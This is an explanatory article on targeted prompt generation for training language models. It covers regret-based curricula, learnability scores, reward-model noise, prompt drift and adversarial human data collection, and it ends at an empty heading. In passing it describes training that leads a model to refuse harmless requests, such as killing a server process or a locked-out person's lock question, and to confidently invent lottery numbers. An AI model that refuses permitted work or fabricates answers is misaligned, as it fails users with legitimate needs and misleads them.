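# Generating new prompts that target a language model's current weaknesses

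## Why create new prompts, and what counts as a weakness

In targeted prompt generation, developers measure where a language model currently does badly, and a person or another model (the prompt generator) then writes new training prompts that target those weaknesses. The usual alternative is a fixed list of prompts used throughout training. A fixed list is cheap and predictable, but fewer of its prompts remain useful as the model improves. New prompts can fix that, but they may train the model on requests that hardly any user would send.

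### Preference training

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, usually a question or an instruction. Preference training teaches a model which responses people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first train a model on example answers until it can follow instructions. They then sample several responses to each prompt, ask people which is better, and use those labels to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they score the first model's responses to more prompts with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

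The Bradley-Terry model converts the labels into scores. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the labels. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the policy's average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, trained on noisy labels.

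Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that developers can minimize directly. Minimizing it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

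Lambert treats this as one part of a longer process. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

### Why a fixed set of prompts runs out

These methods learn from differences between responses to the same prompt. For problems with a right answer, a common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is correct, every difference is zero and the rewards don't change the policy. The same happens if every answer is wrong, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for four algorithms.

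Let p be the pass rate, the share of the policy's sampled answers to a problem that are correct. A group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is over 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.95, and 8% at p = 0.99. The model learns little even from a mixed group when p is near 0 or 1, because the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)), according to *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026).

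A reward model rarely gives responses identical scores, but close scores are enough to slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the inverse cube root of the average variance of the rewards across the training prompts, so cutting that variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. This holds however accurate the reward model is. DPO also slows down, because the weight on each pair's gradient starts at one half and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Once the preferred response's implied reward is 3 higher than the other's, the weight is below 0.05.

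A model can still learn from prompts it appears to have saturated, so Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) go a little too far in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* when they conclude that learning stops once a model saturates a static prompt set. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 35.8 to 38.7, though a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 28.2 to 28.9. One likely reason is that a model can answer a problem correctly eight times and still sometimes get it wrong. A problem with a pass rate of 0.95 passes that filter about two times in three, and the model can then learn from its occasional wrong answers during training.

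Yang and colleagues got more out of the same problems by asking the policy to write wrong solutions on purpose and adding them to the groups as contrast. The averages then reached 41.2 and 31.5. Rewording the problems without changing their meaning left both models below ordinary GRPO, at 37.4 and 27.4. This suggests that refreshing a prompt set requires prompts that ask for something new. Yang and colleagues note that writing good hard problems by hand takes expert effort, reliable checking and careful control over which problems go in.

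Developers can measure when a set of prompts is no longer useful for training. *A-RSI* (2026) describes a training system that decides when to refresh its pool by counting how many distinct prompts still produce differences in reward and tracking how often the answers are correct. It needs the accuracy figure to tell whether the model is solving every problem or failing every one, since neither case produces differences in reward.

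### Choosing prompts and creating them

A developer with a stale prompt set can search a larger collection for better prompts or write new ones. Researchers in active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples get labelled, have dealt with this choice for more than thirty years. The learner can rank a pool of real, unlabelled examples and request labels for the most informative ones (pool-based selection), or it can make up its own examples (query synthesis). *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the main argument for using real examples, that they are bound to be sensible because they come from a real distribution.

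The classic warning about synthesizing queries comes from Baum and Lang, who had earlier made it work. In *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, they trained neural networks with a method that chose the points it wanted labelled, and it could learn randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units. The target network itself supplied the labels in those tests, so every query had an exact answer. In 1992 they reported an attempt to recognize handwritten digits with people as the labellers. The procedure combined two digits into a new image and asked a person to classify it (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018, *Textual Membership Queries*). A typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7 (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997, *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*). People answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

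The blurs were unnatural, and they sat on the boundary between two categories, where Angluin and colleagues say people are generally inconsistent. Better image generation would have fixed only the first problem. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) note that typical examples do not come from this boundary region, so a learner may do well without getting it right. This is less reassuring when someone is deliberately generating training data in that region.

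Generating text looked even less promising than generating images. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, selected from a pool of news headlines because they expected a human teacher to find machine-made text uninterpretable. They requested labels for the texts whose estimated probability of belonging to a category was closest to one half, which cut the number of labels needed by up to 500-fold. In 2018, Zarecki and Markovitch still made synthetic sentences by swapping words for related ones. They also tried a small neural network trained on ten sentences, which produced strings such as "x this film."

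Large language models removed that obstacle because they can write fluent prompts on any subject. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee et al., 2025) describes the result as an effectively infinite search space, whereas a pool contains only the prompts somebody happened to collect. But fluency doesn't make labels more consistent, and a readable prompt may still be one that nobody would send.

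Settles also describes an early success for synthesis, a "robot scientist" that designed its own yeast experiments, ran them, and recorded whether the yeast grew. This cost about a hundredth as much as running randomly generated experiments, and no person had to judge borderline cases. The nearest equivalent for language models is mathematics and code with automatic checking, so prompt generation should be more reliable there than on open-ended requests.

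### Signals of a weakness

The ideal measure of a model's weakness on a prompt would be regret, which is the best possible policy's reward minus the current policy's. Developers can't calculate regret because nobody has the best possible policy, so they use substitutes. Each substitute also selects some prompts on which the current policy has done nothing wrong.

| Signal | How it shows | What else can produce it |
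|---|---|---|
| Low reward | The reward model scores the responses poorly | An impossible prompt; a reward model that scores a whole topic low |
| Wide reward spread | The best response scores far above the worst, or above the average | Errors or noise in the reward model |
| Wrong answer | The final answer fails a check | A faulty answer key; an ambiguous or unsolvable problem |
| Unsafe response | A person or a classifier flags the response | Disagreement between labellers; alarming words in a harmless answer |

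Low reward is probably the least trustworthy sign of a weakness. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment that isn't there, every response may score badly, and training can't produce the summary. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so preference labels alone can't show whether a score of 2 on a tax question is worse than a score of 3 on a poem.

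Reward spread avoids this because it compares responses to a single prompt, so the constant cancels. It guides eva, the prompt-rewriting method of Ye and colleagues. A wide spread means that the policy can produce a response the reward model scores highly but does not do so reliably. That makes the prompt a good one to train on if the reward model is right about which response is better, but it may be wrong. Razin and colleagues show that variance and accuracy are separate properties, so a very inaccurate reward model can still spread its scores widely. Noise alone also produces some spread. If eight responses are equally good and each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 2.8s on average. A developer who picks the prompts with the widest spreads from a large pool will therefore include some on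 which the reward model is merely erratic. New prompts make this harder to notice because, as Razin and colleagues warn, accuracy measured on a benchmark can mislead when the training prompts look different.

Wrong answers are more reliable evidence of a weakness if the checker is sound. An impossible problem has a pass rate of zero, so under GRPO it wastes computation but doesn't reinforce wrong answers. A faulty answer key can do more damage. Suppose the policy solves a problem correctly seven times out of eight, and its one mistake matches the key. That mistake gets the only positive adjustment in the group, so training makes it more common. The measured pass rate of one in eight also makes the problem look hard but solvable.

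Deciding whether a response is unsafe requires judgement, and Xia and colleagues list differences in expertise and cognitive biases among the sources of noise in human labels. Automatic labels can be wrong for simpler reasons. For example, a crude classifier might flag a helpful answer to someone who asks how to kill a frozen process on a server. If a prompt generator treats this as a weakness and writes fifty similar requests, the policy will learn to refuse harmless questions from system administrators.

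Each of these mistakes has a partial check. A stronger model's verified solution proves that a problem is solvable. A second reward model can expose some of the first one's errors, but two reward models trained on similar labels may well make the same errors.

### Three kinds of prompt drift

Even if every generated prompt exposes a real weakness, the training set as a whole can move away from the prompts that the model will meet in use. This movement is prompt drift, and it takes three forms:

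- Artificial wording: the prompts don't read like ones that people write. An everyday request for a recipe might arrive with a persona and six numbered constraints.
- Adversarial intent: the writer wants the model to fail. The wording can be entirely natural, as when someone slips a false premise into a history question.
- Wrong mix of topics: each prompt is realistic, but the proportions are off. Half the set might be combinatorics because that is where the policy struggles.

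A prompt set can have any one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different test. If a classifier can easily tell generated prompts from real ones on the same subject, the wording is artificial. A developer who has a sample of real prompts can detect a wrong mix of topics by comparing topic counts. Intent is harder to infer from the text.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model offers little protection, because in Rafailov and colleagues' objective it is an average over the training prompts. If the training set contains nothing like what real users send, the penalty does not measure how far the policy has moved on their prompts.

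A policy can improve in training and get worse for its users. Suppose its prompts are either everyday requests or logic puzzles, and it is weak on puzzles, so the prompt generator writes mostly puzzles. Training makes the policy much better at puzzles, but it also starts to give laboured, step-by-step answers to simple requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 8.00 | 7.50 |
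| Logic puzzles | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| Average over generated prompts (20% everyday, 80% puzzles) | 4.80 | 7.10 |
| Average over users' prompts (90% everyday, 10% puzzles) | 7.60 | 7.45 |

The average score rises by 2.3 points on the generated prompts but falls slightly on real users' prompts. The puzzles were a real weakness and the policy improved at them, but this training would have left users better off only if puzzles had made up more than one-seventh of their prompts. A developer can't make this calculation without knowing what users send, and Ye and colleagues designed their method for the case where that distribution is unknown.

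## Theory: the prompt generator and the policy as players in a game

Most of the theory behind targeted generation comes from research on simulated robots and mazes. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name, unsupervised environment design, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In this setup, a developer supplies an environment with open settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a teacher chooses those settings while a learner trains. Each complete set of choices is called a level. For language models, the policy is the learner, the prompt generator is the teacher, and a level is a prompt with a way to score the responses.

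### Three objectives for the teacher

Dennis and colleagues compared a teacher that chooses levels at random with one that chooses the levels where the learner earns the least reward and one that chooses the levels where the learner's regret is highest. Each method corresponds to an old rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown.

Suppose a prompt generator has three prompts to choose from, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1:

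- Mastered: "What is 12 × 12?" The policy always answers correctly.
- Learnable: "In how many ways can dominoes cover a 2-by-10 board?" The answer is 89. The policy gets it 40% of the time, and the best possible policy would always get it.
- Impossible: "Which numbers will win next Saturday's lottery?" No policy can do better than a lucky guess, so the reward is practically zero.

The last three columns show how often each objective leads the generator to pick each prompt.

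| Prompt | Policy's reward | Best possible | Regret | Random | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1/3 | never | never |
| Learnable | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1/3 | never | always |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | always | never |

Choosing among the three prompts at random wastes two-thirds of the training, and choosing the one with the lowest reward wastes all of it, because that is always the lottery question, however long the policy trains. Maximizing regret avoids the lottery question because even the best possible policy fails on it, so its regret is zero. Once the policy masters the domino problem, regret is zero on all three prompts and the generator has to find a harder one.

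The best policy also depends on the objective. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. A has the better worst score, although it succeeds on neither level, but its worst regret is 100 and B's is only 1. In another example, a reliable policy scores 75 on all five levels, while each of its rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. The rivals have a higher average, 80, but their worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the reliable policy.

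A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. First, rewards must divide into successes and failures, with a gap between the two groups wider than the range within either one. Second, there must be one policy that can succeed on every solvable level. Mathematics with right and wrong answers meets the first condition, but a reward model's scores for poems do not. The second condition is doubtful for any language model of limited size.

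### PAIRED: a second learner in place of the best policy

Dennis and colleagues trained a second learner to stand in for the best possible policy. They called their method PAIRED, and the two learners the protagonist (the policy the developer cares about) and the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. Both learners attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
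4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

On an impossible level both learners earn no reward, so the teacher earns none either. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the teacher earns the most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so levels get harder gradually.

Comparing a best result with an average also measures inconsistency. Suppose the two learners each solve a level half the time. Over four attempts, the antagonist's best reward averages 0.94 and the protagonist's mean reward averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 even though they are equally skilled. This is useful because a policy that sometimes succeeds can probably learn to succeed more often. It also means that one policy can serve as both antagonist and protagonist, which is roughly how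 eva estimates regret for prompts.

The guarantee concerns a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the three players reach one, and the teacher and antagonist are making their best joint response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as one player, which leaves a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The result then follows from a standard theorem about such games.

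Without the joint condition, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so its regret at equilibrium is at most zero. No level can give higher regret, because the teacher would have switched to it. This guarantees little if the antagonist performs poorly.

In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PAIRED's policies solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Policies trained against a reward-minimizing teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random levels solved neither. Two variants that let different learners take the antagonist's role did worse, which fits the theory because they prevented the teacher and antagonist from coordinating. When Dennis and colleagues changed how the teacher placed objects, the longest routes that the policy learned to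 solve averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 with the usual set-up. They suspect that the teacher's early levels were mostly impossible, so neither learner ever succeeded and the teacher had no difference in their rewards to learn from.

### Keeping hard levels and editing them

A trained teacher is slow to adapt and can exploit quirks of the two learners. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that PAIRED often built simple racetracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Their alternative builds on *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), or PLR, which needs no trained teacher. PLR generates random levels, scores each one by how much the policy could still learn from it, keeps the highest scorers in a buffer, and returns to them during training. It samples old levels from the mixture

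P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness,

where P_score favours high scores, P_staleness favours levels that the policy hasn't seen for a while, and ρ sets the balance. The staleness term is there because scores go out of date as the policy changes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this kind of sampling rule.

Jiang and colleagues showed that PLR is a regret game with two teachers, one choosing at random and one replaying. If the replaying teacher maximizes true regret and supplies a fraction r of the training, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2(1 − r) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 1 when half the training is replay, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. The limit falls to 0.2 with 90% replay and to zero with only replay.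 Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training on new random levels and used them only to measure the policy. Training on less data gave better results on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks. A data gate for prompts likewise tests the policy on each new prompt before the prompt can enter training.

PLR relies on random generation to find good levels, which seldom works in a large space. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. ACCEL trains the policy on a high-regret level, then makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall. It tests the policy on the edited level and keeps that level if its estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built up complicated mazes. Its policies had a typical success rate close to 100% on human-designed test mazes,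 compared with below 80% for PLR.

Editing works if small changes to a level usually produce small changes in regret, which Parker-Holder and colleagues state as a key assumption. This assumption is much less safe for text. For example, changing 49 to 50 in "Find an integer whose square is 49" makes the problem unsolvable. A language model that understands the problem can avoid some such bad edits, but random changes to words would produce them constantly.

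### Learning can stall at the worst case

A minimax regret policy can still perform badly on most tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner but have the goal on opposite sides. The reward is 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The learner can only guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret on each maze is 1, however long it trains. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, and so is the regret. A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore choose T-mazes forever, and the learner may never get good at ordinary ones.

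Ambiguous prompts cause the same problem. "Write 03/04/2026 in words" means March 4 to most American users and 3 April to most British ones, and the prompt doesn't show who is asking. If the answer key accepts only the user's reading, a policy that picks each reading half the time has a regret of 0.5 with either kind of user, and it can't lower one regret without raising the other. A generator that maximizes regret would keep writing ambiguous dates instead of geometry problems on which the policy has a regret of 0.4 but which it could learn to solve.

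Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. It first trains the policy against a regret-maximizing teacher. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that arises on those levels, and starts a new teacher that may use only levels the policy can tell apart from them. In theory, this continues until the teachers have together covered every level. Each stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't increase the worst regret on the remaining ones, because the policy can always behave as before.

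Beukman and colleagues tested this on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The teacher could reveal the correct lever or hide it, and the stakes were ten times higher when it was hidden. PLR trained almost entirely on games where the correct lever was hidden, and its policy then failed even when that lever was visible. ReMiDi's policy did equally well when the correct lever was hidden, and always pulled it when it was visible. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to cause stalling, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that researchers were using inaccurate estimates of regret, so better estimates could make stalling more common.

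### From regret to pass rates

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) showed how inaccurate the estimates were. It examined two standard ones, both of which use a value function, a learned prediction of the reward still to come. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which an attempt goes better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted reward from the best reward so far on that level. The paper compared both estimates with the policy's actual results on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with how learnable a level was and only a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had mastered. Training was therefore spending much of its time on levels where the policy had nothing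 left to learn.

The objective itself seems to be sound. Rutherford and colleagues gave the teacher a near-perfect measure of regret by excluding unsolvable levels and scoring the rest by failure rate, and the policy performed well. It performed badly when they used the same score without excluding unsolvable levels.

They proposed a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This learnability score is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome. Let X be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails, so that the mean of X is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, X² is always equal to X, and its mean is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

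Var(X) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The score p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy solves a problem, is zero for problems the policy always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues also interpret it as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p.

Their method tests the policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains for 50 rounds on an equal mixture of these and new random levels before testing again. It outperformed PLR and training on random levels in four environments. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success, and the advantage appeared on the levels where each method's own policy did worst.

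The drawback is that p, the policy's success rate, has to be estimated from repeated attempts, and the estimated score is zero whenever the attempts all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, that happens 0.8% of the time at p = 0.5 but 43% of the time at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. The error matters more at p = 0.1, because the policy has much more to learn there.

In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) use a score for language models that gives more weight to hard problems. The score is 1 minus the pass rate if at least one sampled answer is correct, and zero otherwise. In effect, it uses the policy's best sampled answer to stand in for the best possible policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the score averages 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p over groups of n answers, which peaks at p ≈ 0.26 when n = 8. The table compares this score with the learnability score and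 with true regret, assuming that a perfect policy would always solve the problem.

| Pass rate | Learnability score | Chance that eight answers agree | Faro and colleagues' score (average, eight answers) | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

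Both scores are close to zero for problems that the policy solves one time in a hundred, even though regret is highest on these problems. This makes sense if the aim is to find problems that will produce a useful update now, but the scores are a poor guide to what the policy can't do.

Faro and colleagues combined their score with replay and editing. They generated puzzles with programs and edited the programs' settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains, instead of the puzzle text. Their approach outperformed a fixed pool of problems on five puzzle, mathematics and graph tasks. On one task, DICE, it scored 71.8 in a long run, against 33.3 for the baseline. This is probably the most faithful application of the theory to language models so far, but it relied on programs that guaranteed a way to check every answer.

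Theory also supports using p(1 − p) in language-model training. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that one small training step increases the expected reward by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Assuming that certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated, it shows that this improvement is at most p(1 − p) times another factor. A prompt with a low score therefore can't produce much improvement, though a high score doesn't guarantee any.

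GRPO weakens the connection because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes p from Foster and colleagues' bound. The update still shrinks as p approaches 1, but by less. All else being equal, the update at p = 0.99 is 20% as large as at p = 0.5 with the division, and 4% as large without it. In experiments that selected existing problems by this score, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 19.1% to 21.8% with one algorithm, and average accuracy over five tests rose from 35.5% to 37.1% with GRPO.

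The theory of regret doesn't require a symmetric score, and Faro and colleagues' score is deliberately asymmetric. *LearnAlign* (2025) makes the choice of p(1 − p) look more settled than it is by describing it as the unique smooth, symmetric function with the right properties.

Scoring prompts by p(1 − p) also doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous prompts. A policy that guesses evenly between March 4 and April 3 has a pass rate of 0.5, so the date question gets the highest possible score. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks with fixed pass-or-fail outcomes, where every attempt is graded against the same answer key.

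### Estimating regret in 2026

Measuring pass rates takes many attempts per level, so researchers have kept looking for estimates of regret that need fewer. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that positive value loss rises when a learner does better than expected, even though it is used to find difficult levels. Their estimate is based on moments when an attempt was going well and then went wrong. Suppose an agent picks up a key, so its predicted reward rises, and then wanders away from the locked door. The high prediction can be used to estimate what a better policy could have earned from there. The method takes the highest prediction within a stretch of the attempt, adds any reward already collected, and subtracts what the agent went on to achieve.

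This works only if the predictions are reasonable. An overoptimistic value function would make impossible levels look promising, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. The estimate improved the results of every method they tried it with. It doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, which has no value function.

*TRACED* (2025) adds a term to positive value loss for errors in predicting what happens next. It proves a tighter bound on the error in regret, provided the term's weight matches constants that a developer would rarely know. One can also train a separate optimal policy for every task, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation required limits how many tasks anyone can evaluate. It instead trains a classifier to predict which tasks are feasible.

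Even computing regret exactly wouldn't bring the players to equilibrium, and the earlier guarantees apply only at equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) provides an algorithm that provably converges when the teacher's gain is the learner's loss. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

### Training can distort what the policy expects

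Choosing hard levels makes them more common in training, and the learner may behave as if those proportions were real. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't see ice on the road. If its teacher often chooses icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive slowly even in good weather.

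If the learner can see everything that determines the right action, and every real situation has some chance of appearing in training, changing the proportions of those situations doesn't change the best policy. The proportions matter when the learner can't see something that determines the right action. For example, "How do I open a lock without the key?" might come from someone locked out of their own flat or from a burglar. Most real askers are probably harmless, but a generator that searches for unsafe responses will treat the asker as a burglar in most such questions and label them accordingly. Because the text is the same in both cases, the policy learns to refuse the person who is locked out too.

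A theory about optimal policies doesn't cover the earlier example, in which a policy trained on logic puzzles started giving laboured answers to everyday requests. A policy can tell a puzzle from a recipe request, so an optimal policy would handle both well. In the example, everyday answers got worse because training on puzzles also changed how the policy responded to other prompts.

In the racing experiments of Jiang and colleagues (2022), PLR scored 543 on tracks with a realistic amount of ice, below the 581 from training on random tracks. Ice-free tracks offered higher rewards and so more regret, which led PLR to train the cars on too little ice, the opposite of the bias in the self-driving example. SAMPLR corrects this by letting the teacher choose unusual tracks but redrawing the hidden ice at each training step, using the real probabilities given what the car has experienced so far.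 It scored 616 on realistic tracks. With ice on 40% of each track, it scored 195, against 43 for PLR.

SAMPLR needs the real probabilities and a simulator that can return to any state. For the lock question, the equivalent would be knowing how often burglars ask it and labeling the training examples in that proportion. A developer might estimate that frequency from user logs for a few common requests, but could hardly do so for every prompt a generator might write.

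### Applying the theory to prompts

A program can check whether a maze has a route to the goal, and success means only reaching that goal. Few prompts can be checked for solvability this way or have such a clear definition of success. The guarantees also assume a suitable stand-in for the best policy and a set of levels that training can cover.

A good stand-in is hard to choose. A second model of similar ability will fail on many of the same prompts, and those prompts will show no regret even if a better model could answer them. A much stronger model can show that a prompt is answerable, but the policy may be too small to learn the answer. Regret then stays high, and the generator gets stuck on that prompt, as it would on a T-maze. Using the policy's own best response avoids this problem, but it reveals only weaknesses that the policy can already overcome by luck.

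An imperfect reward model does more damage, because it can remove the main advantage of regret over low reward. Suppose the policy answers the lottery question eight times. Seven responses say that nobody can know, and the reward model gives each of them 2 out of 10. The eighth confidently invents six numbers and gets 6 out of 10. The best response then beats the average of 2.5 by 3.5, so an impossible prompt looks like a good one to train on, and training on it teaches the policy to make up lottery numbers.

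Scoring errors weaken the guarantee by a bounded amount. If every score is within ε of the true reward, measured regret is off by at most 2ε, because regret is the difference between two scores. The policy with the lowest measured worst-case regret may then have a true worst-case regret up to 4ε above the best achievable, since errors can make its regret look 2ε too low and the best policy's 2ε too high. On a 10-point scale, errors of up to 1 point could leave the true worst-case regret up to 4 points above the best achievable. But ε is the largest error on any prompt and response, and selecting for high measured regret favours large errors, just as selecting for wide reward spread does. Checkable problems with sound answer keys largely avoid this, which is one reason the theory has transferred to them first.

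The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. PAIRED's teacher placed up to 50 walls on a grid with 169 free squares. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. This satisfies the formal assumption that the set of levels is finite, but no training run will get close to an equilibrium over so many prompts, and random search is hopeless. A generator that is itself a language model can find fluent prompts, but it will concentrate on the kinds it tends to write, and the theory's guarantees don't cover prompts that the generator never produces.

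Finally, regret doesn't account for how realistic a task is. This hardly matters in a maze benchmark, where one layout is as legitimate as another. For a chatbot, a request for a sonnet in Morse code might have more regret than any question about tax, and a minimax regret policy would give up quality on the tax questions if that improved the sonnet. Dennis and colleagues say that environment design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test conditions. A developer with a large, recent sample of users' prompts partly has such a model. They could restrict the generator to edits of those prompts and use regret only to decide which ones to edit, but they would lose any worst-case guarantee for prompts unlike those in the sample.

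## Experiments with people who write questions to fool a model

Before language models could write usable prompts, researchers paid people to look for models' weaknesses. In dynamic adversarial data collection, a person writes questions for a live model, sees its answers, and earns a bonus for each question the model gets wrong. Other people check the questions, and the researchers retrain the model on them before the next round. These experiments used small models and tasks with one right answer. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned hundreds of writers either to fool a model or to write ordinary questions, which makes it possible to separate the effect of targeting the model's weaknesses from the effect of having more data.

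### How a round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds on natural language inference. In this task, the model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Each attempt had four steps:

1. The writer received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect," and wrote a statement to match.
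2. The model classified the statement, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The writer earned the bonus only if they confirmed the label.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model chose "neither."

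The models became harder to fool. In the first round, 18.3% of the statements produced an error that the checkers confirmed. This fell to 8.1% in the second round and was 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. The average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

The share of apparent errors that the checkers confirmed also fell, from 62% in the first round to 49% in the other two. This share is likely to fall whenever a model improves. Suppose writers give the wrong label to 5% of their statements, and the model disagrees with every wrong label. If the model also misjudges 20% of the correctly labelled statements, 79% of its apparent errors are real. If retraining cuts that 20% to 5%, only 49% are real, though the writers are as careful as before. Checking therefore matters more as the model improves. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were much more useful for training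 than unchecked ones, especially in later rounds.

They also replaced some of the ordinary training data with an equal amount of adversarial data. Accuracy on the first round's adversarial questions rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. Accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, changed by half a percentage point or less.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform for inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They acknowledged a real risk of unnatural data and warned that writers might concentrate on one flaw while the model forgot what it had learned in earlier rounds. An adversarial inference example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary one.

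### A randomized comparison

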